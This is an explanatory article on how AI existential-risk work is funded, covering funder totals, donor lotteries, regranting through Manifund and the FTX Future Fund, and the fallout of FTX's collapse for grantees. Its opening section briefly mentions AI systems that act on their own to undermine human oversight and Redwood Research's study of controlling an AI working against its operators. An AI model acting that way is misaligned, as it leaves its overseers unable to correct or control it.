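# Funding AI existential risk work through donor lotteries, regranting, impact certificates and crowdsourced evaluation

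## The money behind AI existential risk work and the problem of allocating it

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Efforts to reduce it include research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, tests of what new systems can do, protection against theft and misuse, and work on laws and international agreements. Founders Pledge, which advises company founders on their giving, is concerned about systems that break into computer networks, help people make bioweapons, or act on their own in ways that undermine human oversight. AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Donations fund most of the work outside the companies, and a handful of large foundations give most of that money. Some donors have tried other ways of deciding who gets funded: drawing lots for control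 of pooled donations, giving experts their own budgets, combining several evaluators' judgements by formula, paying for results after the fact, and pooling the opinions of many people.

The recipients include both organisations and individuals. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of an AI system that may be working against its operators, and METR measures what AI systems can do. Policy organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study and propose rules. Among individuals, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $202,000 for research led by James Payor and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell. Other recipients are between jobs or training for new ones. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, MATS, a research training programme, admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni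 now work full-time in AI safety and security.

### How much money there is

The fullest public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs an online platform for funding projects and is one of the funders listed. The bulletin covers "AI safety", which is somewhat broader than existential risk. The last column of the table below summarises the bulletin's descriptions of the funders.

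| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who chooses the grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Staff, advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Staff |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Staff, from a pooled fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Evaluators, combined by formula |
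| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Evaluators, combined by formula |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | About one full-time person |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Staff, mostly for academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11M | Staff |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Staff |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Regrantors and individual donors |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Fund managers |

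The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, but both sums are rough. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving, for instance, made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is among the least certain entries, because by November the foundation had still not listed the AI grants it said in June it was finalising.

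The largest entry belongs to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund got its 2025 figure of $409 million by adding two public grant lists, which omit some large AI grants and one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives a lower 2025 total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. Because the two figures measure different things, the true total for AI alone could be higher or lower than $351 million. Both also count commitments, which can take years to spend. Redwood's latest grant, for example, is more than $70 million over two years.

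The match is closer for the smaller funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, but about $9.7 million of that was matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Longterm Wiki reproduces an account of a round whose size fits 2025, in which about $29 million was for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 before its giving fell to $1.2 million. Its managers then stepped back and decided to shut it in August 2026, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*.

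The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, which use the unusual mechanisms, together account for $41 million of the 2025 total, or 7%. The share is 8% using Coefficient's own figure, and 6% counting only the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. For 2026, with Lightcone Commons added, the sum is $117 million, nearly three times as much money but only about 6% of the larger total. The table has no row for donor lotteries or impact certificates.

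The mechanisms may well be marginal for a large research organisation, but they matter more to applicants whom the large funders never consider. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis find most of their grantees through their own research, and Coefficient usually does too. If Coefficient is excluded from the 2025 total, the mechanisms' share rises to about a quarter.

The money comes from fewer people than the list of funders suggests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. In the fund's main 2026 round, according to Manifund, Tallinn put up $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Both are also funding Lightcone Commons. Much of the change from the newer mechanisms is therefore in who decides how to spend a few people's fortunes.

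### How a grant gets made

A staffed foundation employs people to find projects, investigate them and recommend grants. At Coefficient Giving a typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the investigator who proposes it. A committee fund collects money from many donors and lets a small group of managers, often part-time, decide on applications together. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way.

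Many recipients have no charitable status, which makes it awkward for a foundation to pay them. The foundation can instead pay a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that pays out the money for the project and is legally responsible for how the project spends it. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, the charity Ashgro receives the money for AI Safety Camp, and Lightcone Infrastructure receives the money for Lorell.

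When grantmakers argue about whether a grant was good, they consider its counterfactual impact, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to a project that had a 60% chance of getting the same sum from someone else. On average, the donor has added only $20,000 to the project. The other $30,000 has in effect gone to whatever the other funder does with the money it saved, which might be better or worse. This is hard to calculate in practice because strong groups often have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a technical research group, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's supporters, and it is unclear which of them would have filled a gap left by another.

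Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few achieve enough to justify the whole portfolio. If a funder makes twenty grants of $50,000 each, and nineteen come to nothing but one does $10 million worth of good, the $1 million portfolio has returned ten times its cost, even though a reviewer who picked a grant at random would have had a 95% chance of finding a failure. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* commits the Long-Term Future Fund's successor to something close to this policy, with early-stage grants, fast decisions and a tolerance for failure. But a bad grantmaker's record looks much the same as a good one's until a hit arrives.

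### Why allocation is hard

Funders cannot directly measure how much a grant reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. A malaria charity, by comparison, can count the nets it hands out and, with some effort, deaths. Funders of AI risk work have to rely on intermediate signs such as papers, trained researchers or new laws, whose value informed people dispute. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the Transformative AI Fund for donors even though the organisation had not yet evaluated it. The page gives the general reason that specialised grantmakers do better in a field that moves quickly and whose impact is hard to measure.

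Grant size is a separate problem. Coefficient's 232 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while the 144 projects funded through Manifund averaged about $41,000. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects seeking money, Brooks (2026) argues that large institutions struggle to evaluate grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost-effectively. A rough calculation supports this. Manifund counts 43 people working on grants in Coefficient's AI teams. If they commit $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for about $23 million, or about $100,000 per working day. At that rate, a $30,000 grant would get two to three hours of one person's time, which leaves little time to read a proposal, interview a stranger and check references.

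Few people are available to do the checking. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling up its impact. Part-time evaluators are short of time too. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz describes serving as one for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, when he and his colleagues each had a nominal 30 hours to evaluate over 200 applications. That allows about nine minutes per application if they spend no time on discussion. He worked more than the 30 hours and still felt short of time, even though he had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds.

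The information an evaluator needs is also spread across many people. Brooks describes opportunities that circulate in private emails and chat channels, funders who each gather the same information from scratch, and experienced grantmakers whose real opinions never reach newcomers. An outsider often can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will close within months. Applicants know, but they have a strong incentive to promote themselves. Oliver Habryka, the founder of Lightcone Commons, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this often makes evaluation adversarial.

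All three sources had an interest in reporting a shortage of evaluators. Brooks was launching a product, Mowshowitz was about to evaluate for a platform that passes 2% of the money on to its evaluators, and Coefficient's statement comes from a post that was partly a recruiting pitch. Still, a large foundation, a part-time evaluator and a platform builder all report the same shortage, and the hours and application counts are specific enough to believe. The evidence that many good small projects go unfunded as a result is weaker, because outsiders can't tell whether funders rejected a project or never had time to look at it.

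Large funders are adapting too. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute working on AI safety. In September 2026 it handed responsibility for its career-change grants to BlueDot, which suggests that it also thinks others are better placed to make small grants.

### The expected money from AI company staff

All of this becomes more pressing if a lot of new money arrives. The main expected source is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that its value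 moves with the share price.

Staff have also made pledges. About half of them take part in a scheme under which the company matches gifts of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The match is three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates of about $23 billion in staff pledges, $53 billion in matching shares and $80 billion in a separate company fund. At least the match is backed by shares, since the company has reserved more than 550 million for it. Those shares are worth about $46 billion at the listing price of $83, compared with $52 billion at the roughly $95 that TechCrunch used. The difference of about $6 billion is more than ten times the total of the 2025 column above.

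The sums already given, or firmly promised by the company, are far smaller. The company fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, and Anthropic separately gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. Neither sum is for existential risk work. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a sale in early 2026 let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, so staff have already had some chance to give. Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027.

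Even then, a gift may take years to reach a working charity. Some of the shares will probably go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. United States law sets no deadline for those grants, so the money can stay in the account indefinitely without funding any research.

There is less information about donations by OpenAI staff. The company let current and former staff donate vested shares in November 2025, about 18 months late, after earlier rounds in 2021 and 2022, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). The article mentions gifts that could reach millions of dollars but gives no total for what staff donated.

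Nobody knows what share of this money will go to AI risk. TechCrunch interviews suggest that it will go towards AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. But the movement supports a broad range of causes, and Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, expects animal causes to benefit too. If only 5% of the estimated staff pledges and matching shares went to AI safety, that would be $3.8 billion, nearly seven times the 2025 total. The money could arrive slowly, or shrink if the share price falls. Coefficient Giving is helping grantees expand now, partly so that they can use such money well if it comes.

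### The mechanisms compared

The first two rows describe the conventional arrangements, for comparison.

| Mechanism | Who decides | When | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed foundation | Employees, within limits the donors set | Before the work | Usually one or a few large donors |
| Committee fund | A small group of managers | Before the work | Many donors, pooled |
| Donor lottery | One donor, whom a weighted draw selects | Before the work, after the draw | All the entrants' |
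| Regranting | Each regrantor alone | Before the work, often within days | Donors who give regrantors budgets |
| S-process | Several evaluators, combined by formula, and the funders | Before the work, in rounds | One or more large funders |
| Impact certificates and retroactive funding | Investors at first, then the retroactive funder | Final payment after results appear | Investors' at first, then the retroactive funder's |
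| Crowdsourced evaluation | Many donors, voters or reviewers | Usually before the work | The crowd's own, a matching pool's, or both |

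## Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw selects one of them to choose which charities receive all of it. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. A foundation can pay staff to investigate grants, but it makes little sense for someone giving $5,000 to spend two weeks deciding where it should go. In a donor lottery, only the winner does that work, and does it for a much larger sum.

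### How a draw works

Giving What We Can's *Donor Lotteries In Depth* sets out the rules of the best-known version. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, ran the lottery until January 2025. The organiser first fixes the size of the pot, or "block". Donors give money before a close date and get a tax receipt straight away, since each entry is an ordinary donation. At a later lock date, the organiser stops accepting late payments and assigns each donor a range of ticket numbers. In the last lottery, the lock date was two weeks after the close date, and the draw was a week after that.

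The winning number comes from a public source outside the organiser's control, the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a new random value every minute. Each value is signed, time-stamped and chained to the one before, so nobody can alter it later without leaving a trace. The value's first ten base-16 digits give a whole number between 0 and 1,099,511,627,775 (16^10 − 1). Each ticket covers a share of that range equal to the donor's share of the pot. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $200,000 pot gets 2.5% of the range, which is 27,487,790,694 consecutive numbers, and wins if the winning number is one of them.

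Donors rarely fill the pot exactly, so a guarantor takes the unsold tickets. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Giving What We Can and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 donors put $108,577.65 into the last pot of $200,000, which left the guarantor with about 46% of the tickets. If one of those had won, the guarantor would have decided where the donors' money went. An entrant won instead, so the guarantor had to supply the missing $91,422.35. The guarantor neither gains nor loses in expectation, but must be able to spare the money.

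When donors give more than one block holds, the organiser opens a second block and uses the same winning number for both. In Giving What We Can's example, Alice, Bob and Carol together put $60,000 into a $100,000 block, and then Dave adds $50,000. Dave gets $40,000 worth of tickets in the first block and $10,000 worth in the second, arranged so that no single number wins him both. His chance of winning is still 50%, and the guarantor never has to cover more than one block. The two blocks can have different winners, who each direct $100,000.

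Entrants donate their money to the host charity, so the winner has no legal control over it and can only recommend grants, which the host can refuse. Giving What We Can gave the final say to the charities that held the money. These charities could fund only work allowed by their own charitable purposes and their countries' tax law, but if they couldn't follow a recommendation, the winner could suggest another. The first lottery, run through a donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable, had weaker guarantees. In *Donor lotteries*, Shulman (2016) told entrants that Vanguard was free to ignore the winner, that no binding contract existed, and that the arrangement relied on honour and reputation. He thought a refusal would be quite exceptional.

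For AI risk work, the limits on who can receive the money probably matter more than the small chance that a grant is arbitrarily refused. Shulman notes that winnings from such a lottery can't go to political contributions or informal help to particular people. A winner who wanted to fund an independent researcher would need a fiscal sponsor, and one who wanted to support a candidate promising AI regulation would have to use other money.

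### The arithmetic

A donor who puts x into a pot of size P has a chance x/P of directing P, so on average directs x. A $5,000 entry in a $200,000 pot has a 2.5% chance of winning, so the donor directs $5,000 on average, the same amount as by giving alone. The lottery does change the expected research time. If the donor would do 80 hours of research after winning and none after losing, the expected time is 2.5% of 80 hours, or 2 hours.

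Suppose a donor's time is worth $50 an hour, so 80 hours of research cost $4,000. A person giving $5,000 directly would have to make the gift 80% more valuable to justify the work, while a lottery winner directing $200,000 would need an improvement of only 2%. If the research makes the money go 10% further, the winner has added the equivalent of $20,000, and each $5,000 entry has gained $500 on average for $100 of expected time. The hourly rate and the 10% are invented, but the break-even point falls from 80% to 2% because the pot is forty times the size of the gift.

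A careful donor loses nothing in expectation by pooling money with careless ones. Shulman works through the case of ten people who each put in $10,000. Each donor has a 90% chance of losing control of their own $10,000 and a 10% chance of gaining control of the others' $90,000. The expected loss and the expected gain are both $9,000, so on average no money moves from one person's causes to another's. This is true whether the other nine favour AI safety research, an opera house or something completely useless. If the other entrants care about other things, a donor who cares only about AI risk will probably see the pot go elsewhere, but on average AI risk gets as much as it would have without the lottery.

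Shulman allows one exception, which is when other entrants would fund something harmful and could do more harm per dollar with a large sum than with a small one. The lottery then helps them just as it helps everyone else.

### Shulman's argument for entering

Carl Shulman first described the scheme in *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) and made a fuller case for it that December. He starts from the claim that research costs roughly the same whatever the size of the gift. In his example, Alice has $1,000 to give, and hundreds of hours of investigation, by her or a charity, would cost more than that. This is hard to dispute, but small donors can also use existing research, such as a charity evaluator's recommendations. Alice gains from a lottery only if a winner's own research would improve on what is already available.

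He also claims that someone with $100,000 can invite proposals, fund a new post or help start an organisation, and will get more of experts' time, while Alice can only give to charities that are already raising money publicly. Both claims are about increasing returns to scale, meaning that the second $50,000 does more good than the first, or at least that $100,000 given by one person does more good than $1,000 given by each of a hundred people.

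The returns don't always increase. Shulman's counterexample is a charity with a budget of $50,000, which would probably much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10% chance of $100,000. Suppose each dollar does $1 of good up to the first extra $10,000 and 50 cents of good after that. A gift of $100,000 then does $55,000 of good, so a 10% chance of it is worth $5,500, compared with $10,000 for the certain gift. The argument therefore also requires the donor's money to be small compared with everything else going to the cause. This is easily true of AI safety as a whole, where one foundation commits hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but not of a three-person project that depends on a few supporters.

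A donor who accepts all this could gamble instead, or buy risky investments and donate the proceeds if they pay off. Shulman agrees this would work in principle. A donor lottery is cheaper, though, because donors don't have to pay a bookmaker's margin or set up a special brokerage account. He also suggests replacing the random number with a bet on some future event. Donors could then arrange to have more money if, say, a technology they worry about arrives early, or let the better forecasters win the pot.

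He advises small donors to use lotteries to reach between $50,000 and $500,000. Above that, he expects winners to overlook small opportunities and run into diminishing returns, and a single huge pool would put all the money at risk from one mishap. The range suits one part of AI risk funding fairly well, since a winner with $200,000 could make several of the small grants that large institutions reportedly struggle to evaluate. An AI company employee with a few million dollars to give would gain little from a lottery, since that amount is already large enough to justify doing the research.

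### From the first draw to the last

Paul Christiano, who ran the first lottery with Shulman, planned a pot of $100,000. His donor-advised fund would cover any shortfall, with a 1% fee for taking on the risk. *Donor lottery details* (Christiano, 2017) reports that by January 2017, 18 people had put in $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Christiano cut the pot to match, which removed his risk, and dropped the fee. The winner could still take a double-or-nothing bet to get up to $100,000. He also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms so that people could detect any change made after the draw. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won, having put in $5,050 for an 11% chance.

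The main practical problem was Vanguard's $5,000 minimum contribution, which left smaller donors looking for partners. Christiano solved it with donation swaps, in which the entrant gives to a charity the organiser already planned to support, and the organiser puts that amount into the pot instead of giving it to the charity. He estimated that he spent three to four hours of his own time and expected later rounds to take very little.

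He and Shulman then asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, to run the next one. The pots grew, and an earlier version of the EA Forum's history of donor lotteries says that one donor won the right to allocate $500,000 in mid-2021 and two won the right to allocate $2.5 million between them in January 2022. By then, Effective Altruism Funds, a family of grantmaking funds, was hosting the lotteries. Giving What We Can later took over, and the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* gives the prize in the draw of 24 January 2023 as $2 million.

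After that the guarantor withdrew, for reasons that Giving What We Can said had nothing to do with the lottery, and the organisation offered a block of only $100,000 in its next lottery. The one after that, for $200,000, was its last. In April 2025 Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) listed the lottery among the projects it was dropping to concentrate on its giving pledge. The organisation was then in early talks with Effective Altruism Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about a handover. In December 2025 Lorenzo Buonanno, who had helped announce the last lottery, said that Giving What We Can wouldn't run another but that people could organise their own if enough were interested.

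Giving What We Can counts 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. This total seems inconsistent with the history above, since the 2021, 2022 and 2023 draws alone add up to $5 million. It may leave out pots that the guarantor won. Either figure is tiny compared with what the main AI funders spend. The $4.7 million, for all causes over seven years, is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving put towards AI in 2025.

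### What the winners did with the money

The EA Forum's history of donor lotteries cites reports by three winners. *Donor Lottery Debrief* (Telleen-Lawton, 2020), by the first winner, is the most informative about the mechanism, partly because Telleen-Lawton is frank about what went wrong.

Telleen-Lawton gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism and $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a group that made Covid-19 forecasts for governments and other decision-makers. He had met the Czech group's leaders while teaching at two workshops they hosted near Prague in October 2017, and was impressed by how they ran them. The group's director, who had worked roughly full-time for very little pay, had just left for a salaried job. The grant paid for one full-time post, and Telleen-Lawton believes the group would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to hire anyone. During that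 time it helped to organise a summer school on AI alignment and a research programme on AI safety. His estimate of eight months comes from conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the group's leaders, who was unlikely to be neutral about the grant. But the effect he describes is specific, and it is plausible because the group's largest previous gift was about half as big.

He says the larger sum changed how he behaved. With $5,000, he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With about $46,000, he looked for projects that would do something noticeably different because of his money, as Shulman had predicted. He took more than three years to spend the pot because he no longer wanted to give to well-known groups that seemed able to get what they needed from large funders. He estimates that he lost at least $5,000 in growth by leaving the money badly invested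 in the meantime. He thinks his biggest mistake was failing to advertise that he had money to give, since neither recipient knew about it until he or a friend found them.

Adam Gleave won the 2017 lottery and directed $100,000. *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (Sempere, 2021) names four recipients: ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster; AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and Wild-Animal Suffering Research. *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) explains how he reached his decisions, mainly to help other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still needed money. A winner's research can therefore inform donations from outside the lottery pot.

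Sempere also tried to estimate the lottery's impact in quality-adjusted research papers, counting a "particularly valuable" paper as 1 unit and a "fairly valuable" one as 0.1. He put the grants at 0.5 to 4 units and the written report at 0.05 to 0.25. For the difference made by Gleave winning instead of another entrant, he gave a range of −0.05 to 0.5, with a rough central guess of 0.1. By these estimates, most of the value came from giving $100,000 to sensible recipients, and much less came from Gleave being the winner. Sempere calls the estimates highly speculative, and they are closer to one well-informed person's impressions than to measurements.

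Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who won the 2018–19 lottery, published his report in two parts in December 2020, two years after that lottery opened. Gleave's report came out eleven months after his lottery opened, and Telleen-Lawton's more than three and a half years after his draw. Reports can lag behind the grants they describe, but some winners still had unspent balances when Giving What We Can closed the lottery in 2025. Slow giving is a drawback for donors who think the next few years of AI development matter most.

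Very little of the money in the first two pots went to work on AI alone. Of the six recipients that Telleen-Lawton and Gleave chose, only AI Impacts works exclusively on AI, although the Czech group ran AI programmes and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute covers AI among other risks. A lottery isn't tied to a cause, so how much goes to AI depends on who enters and who wins.

### Objections

The usual alternative to a lottery for someone with $5,000 is a committee fund. Its managers make grants for a living, see hundreds of applications and know what other funders have turned down, so they may choose better than a donor picked at random. Supporters of lotteries argue that the winner can always give the pot to such a fund, in which case the entrants have lost only some time, and that they gain if the winner finds something better. This argument holds as long as winners can tell when they've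 found something better. An overconfident winner can do worse than the fund and never find out, because grants in this field seldom produce a clear result.

Telleen-Lawton was himself unsure he would find good projects that funders with similar values and more time to look had missed. In three years he found two. He heard about the second from a colleague in April 2020, when the project was already deciding how many forecasters and engineers it could afford to take on. He committed the money quickly because institutions' funding cycles might have taken much longer. He credits living and working among effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area for hearing about such projects. His experience therefore supports lotteries mainly for entrants with good contacts.

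A lottery winner may also give the money more attention than a professional grantmaker would. Each of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers handles about $100,000 per working day, as calculated in the previous section, so a $200,000 grant would get about 16 hours. A winner who spends 80 hours on a pot of that size gives it five times as much. A specialist's hour is probably worth more than an amateur's, but perhaps not five times more when the grants are small and the winner knows the applicants.

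Another complaint is that winners can easily give the pot to a fund, and if most would do so, the draw, the guarantor and the ticket ranges are an elaborate way of donating to that fund. If 80 hours of research improves the use of the money by 10%, but half of all winners defer to a fund without doing any, the expected improvement falls to 5%. Giving What We Can advised people to enter only if they, or someone they trusted, would put in the time. Its staff also advised the winners, which may have led some to work harder and others to rely on the advice. Choosing between funds also takes effort, and a winner who studies several before picking one has done more research than most small donors do. Deferring was less attractive in 2017 than it later became, because Effective Altruism Funds was, in Sempere's words, not "as active or as legible".

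Some people object that a single winner will hear about fewer projects than twenty donors acting separately, and that one person's blind spots will affect the whole pool. Shulman concedes that pooling can lose local knowledge, and says that donors who have such knowledge should expect diminishing returns from larger gifts and may do better on their own. But twenty donors who each spend only an hour or two choosing are likely to pick from the same few famous charities, as Telleen-Lawton would have done, so a lottery may lose less diversity than it seems to. A winner can also split the money among several recipients, as Gleave did. Neither point helps much with a grant that could do real damage, and Telleen-Lawton would leave risky projects to institutions where several people review each grant.

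Most entrants lose, so they never have to think hard about where to give and get no practice at it. Shulman suggests keeping back a small part of one's budget to donate directly, and says it would be better not to enter at all if the practice is valuable enough and the gains from scale are small enough.

Finally, the scheme looks odd to outsiders. Telling friends that you gave $5,000 and a stranger decided where it went won't persuade many of them to do the same. A commenter on Deere's *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (2017) asked whether giving directly to charities might be better for this reason. Part of the oddness comes from the mistaken belief that the lottery leaves an important decision to chance, which people dislike. Chance only selects the person who decides, and that person is supposed to deliberate more than any entrant would have alone.

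Lack of trust is harder to dismiss as a reason for not entering. In December 2016 one reader told Shulman that the lottery was a very good idea but that he wouldn't contribute, because he didn't know the organisers and couldn't justify the time to look into their reputations. He wanted a registered charity to run it every year. Charities did run it from 2017 onwards, with published terms and a public source of random numbers, and some donors entered with much larger sums. The pot's size alone is a poor measure of demand, because the guarantor could supply much of it. The first lottery had 18 entrants, and the last one, eight years later, had 21.

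## Regranting

In regranting, donors give budgets to several people, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to fund. A donor, or an organisation acting for donors, chooses regrantors because it trusts their judgement, whereas a lottery winner gets control of other people's money by chance.

A committee fund also relies on people who know the field, but they vote. According to a former member of the Long-Term Future Fund who commented on Manifund's 2023 launch post, the fund's managers scored each proposal and funded those whose average passed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 6 out of 10. One of five managers has worked with the applicant and gives a 10, while the other four have never heard of her and give a 4. The average is 5.2, so the applicant gets nothing. If the first manager were a regrantor, the applicant would get the money. But a regrantor's freedom to act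 on their own judgment also lets one overconfident person fund something harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

An adviser, unlike a regrantor, has no budget. The FTX Future Fund (2022), the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, used both. Its more than 50 "grant recommenders" could suggest grants on a short form. Staff gave these suggestions some weight, but recommenders couldn't promise anyone money. Staff could still block a regrantor's grant, though they mainly checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest.

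### From donor to grantee

In June 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to the Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship. He made the grant as a regrantor for Manifund, so the money came from other donors.

Donors give to Manifund's registered charity. They can let Manifund divide the money, add to the budgets of particular regrantors, or nominate new ones. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs, so giving regrantors $100,000 costs $105,000. In 2025 each regrantor was due to get at least $100,000. Regrantors find projects through people they know or among the proposals that applicants post on Manifund's website.

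The regrantor then publishes the amount and the reasons. Nanda wrote that he saw no adverse selection (funding a project that better-informed funders had already declined) because other funders had overlooked the fellowship. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and within its charitable mission, and pays the money into the recipient's account on the site. It can pay individuals and companies as well as charities, so independent researchers don't need to find a fiscal sponsor. In 2023 it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

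Most of the grants are small. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists all 146 grants of the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less, including $600 to help someone present a poster in Tokyo. The largest was Nanda's $200,000 grant to Forethought, which researches how the world should handle superintelligent AI. The ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40% of the money.

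### The FTX Future Fund's programme

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund ran the largest trial of regranting. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) announced 21 regrantors that February, with budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend in about six months. The fund kept their names private. By April it had over 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000, and had set aside more than $100 million for them.

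By mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth $11 million, were for AI. The FTX Future Fund usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. In one case a regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for Leach to choose it over a job at a law firm.

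Most of this money went out in large grants, although regranting is usually recommended for small ones. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million, and the largest was $5 million for Elicit, an AI research assistant. The 110 grants below $50,000 totaled only $2 million.

The fund's staff thought the grants were about as good as their own, and that they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. The grants also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call that had drawn over 1,700 applications, though this doesn't count other people's time. About 80% of the money went to grants that staff would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. If so, the regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects.

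All of this was the fund's assessment of its own programme after less than four months, before most grantees had produced much. The staff said it was too early to judge whether the new projects were going well, and planned a fuller review after the trial ended in the autumn. Manifund later put the programme's total at about $100 million, but this may be the budget rather than the amount spent, since the fund had set aside roughly that sum.

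### What FTX's collapse did to grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned at about the same time and said that many grants they had promised would probably go unpaid, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports. Grantees faced this risk whether a regrantor or the fund's staff had picked them.

Some grantees had made plans that depended on money they never received. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant. The fund hadn't paid any of it when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February.

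Other grantees had received their money and might have to give it back. United States bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company's estate to reclaim certain earlier payments to repay creditors, who here included customers with money on the exchange. Howcroft mentions a 90-day window before the filing, but grantees paid earlier were also at risk. The estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, over payments going back to March 2022. Habryka, who heads Lightcone, says it had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it before the collapse. Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused.

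According to its *EV updates*, Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that hosted several effective altruism projects, settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503, equal to everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, Molly quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The estate's lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

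The FTX estate's deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. Molly writes in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that grantees should be safe if the estate hadn't sued them by then and they hadn't agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that foreign law might give the estate longer, six years in his case.

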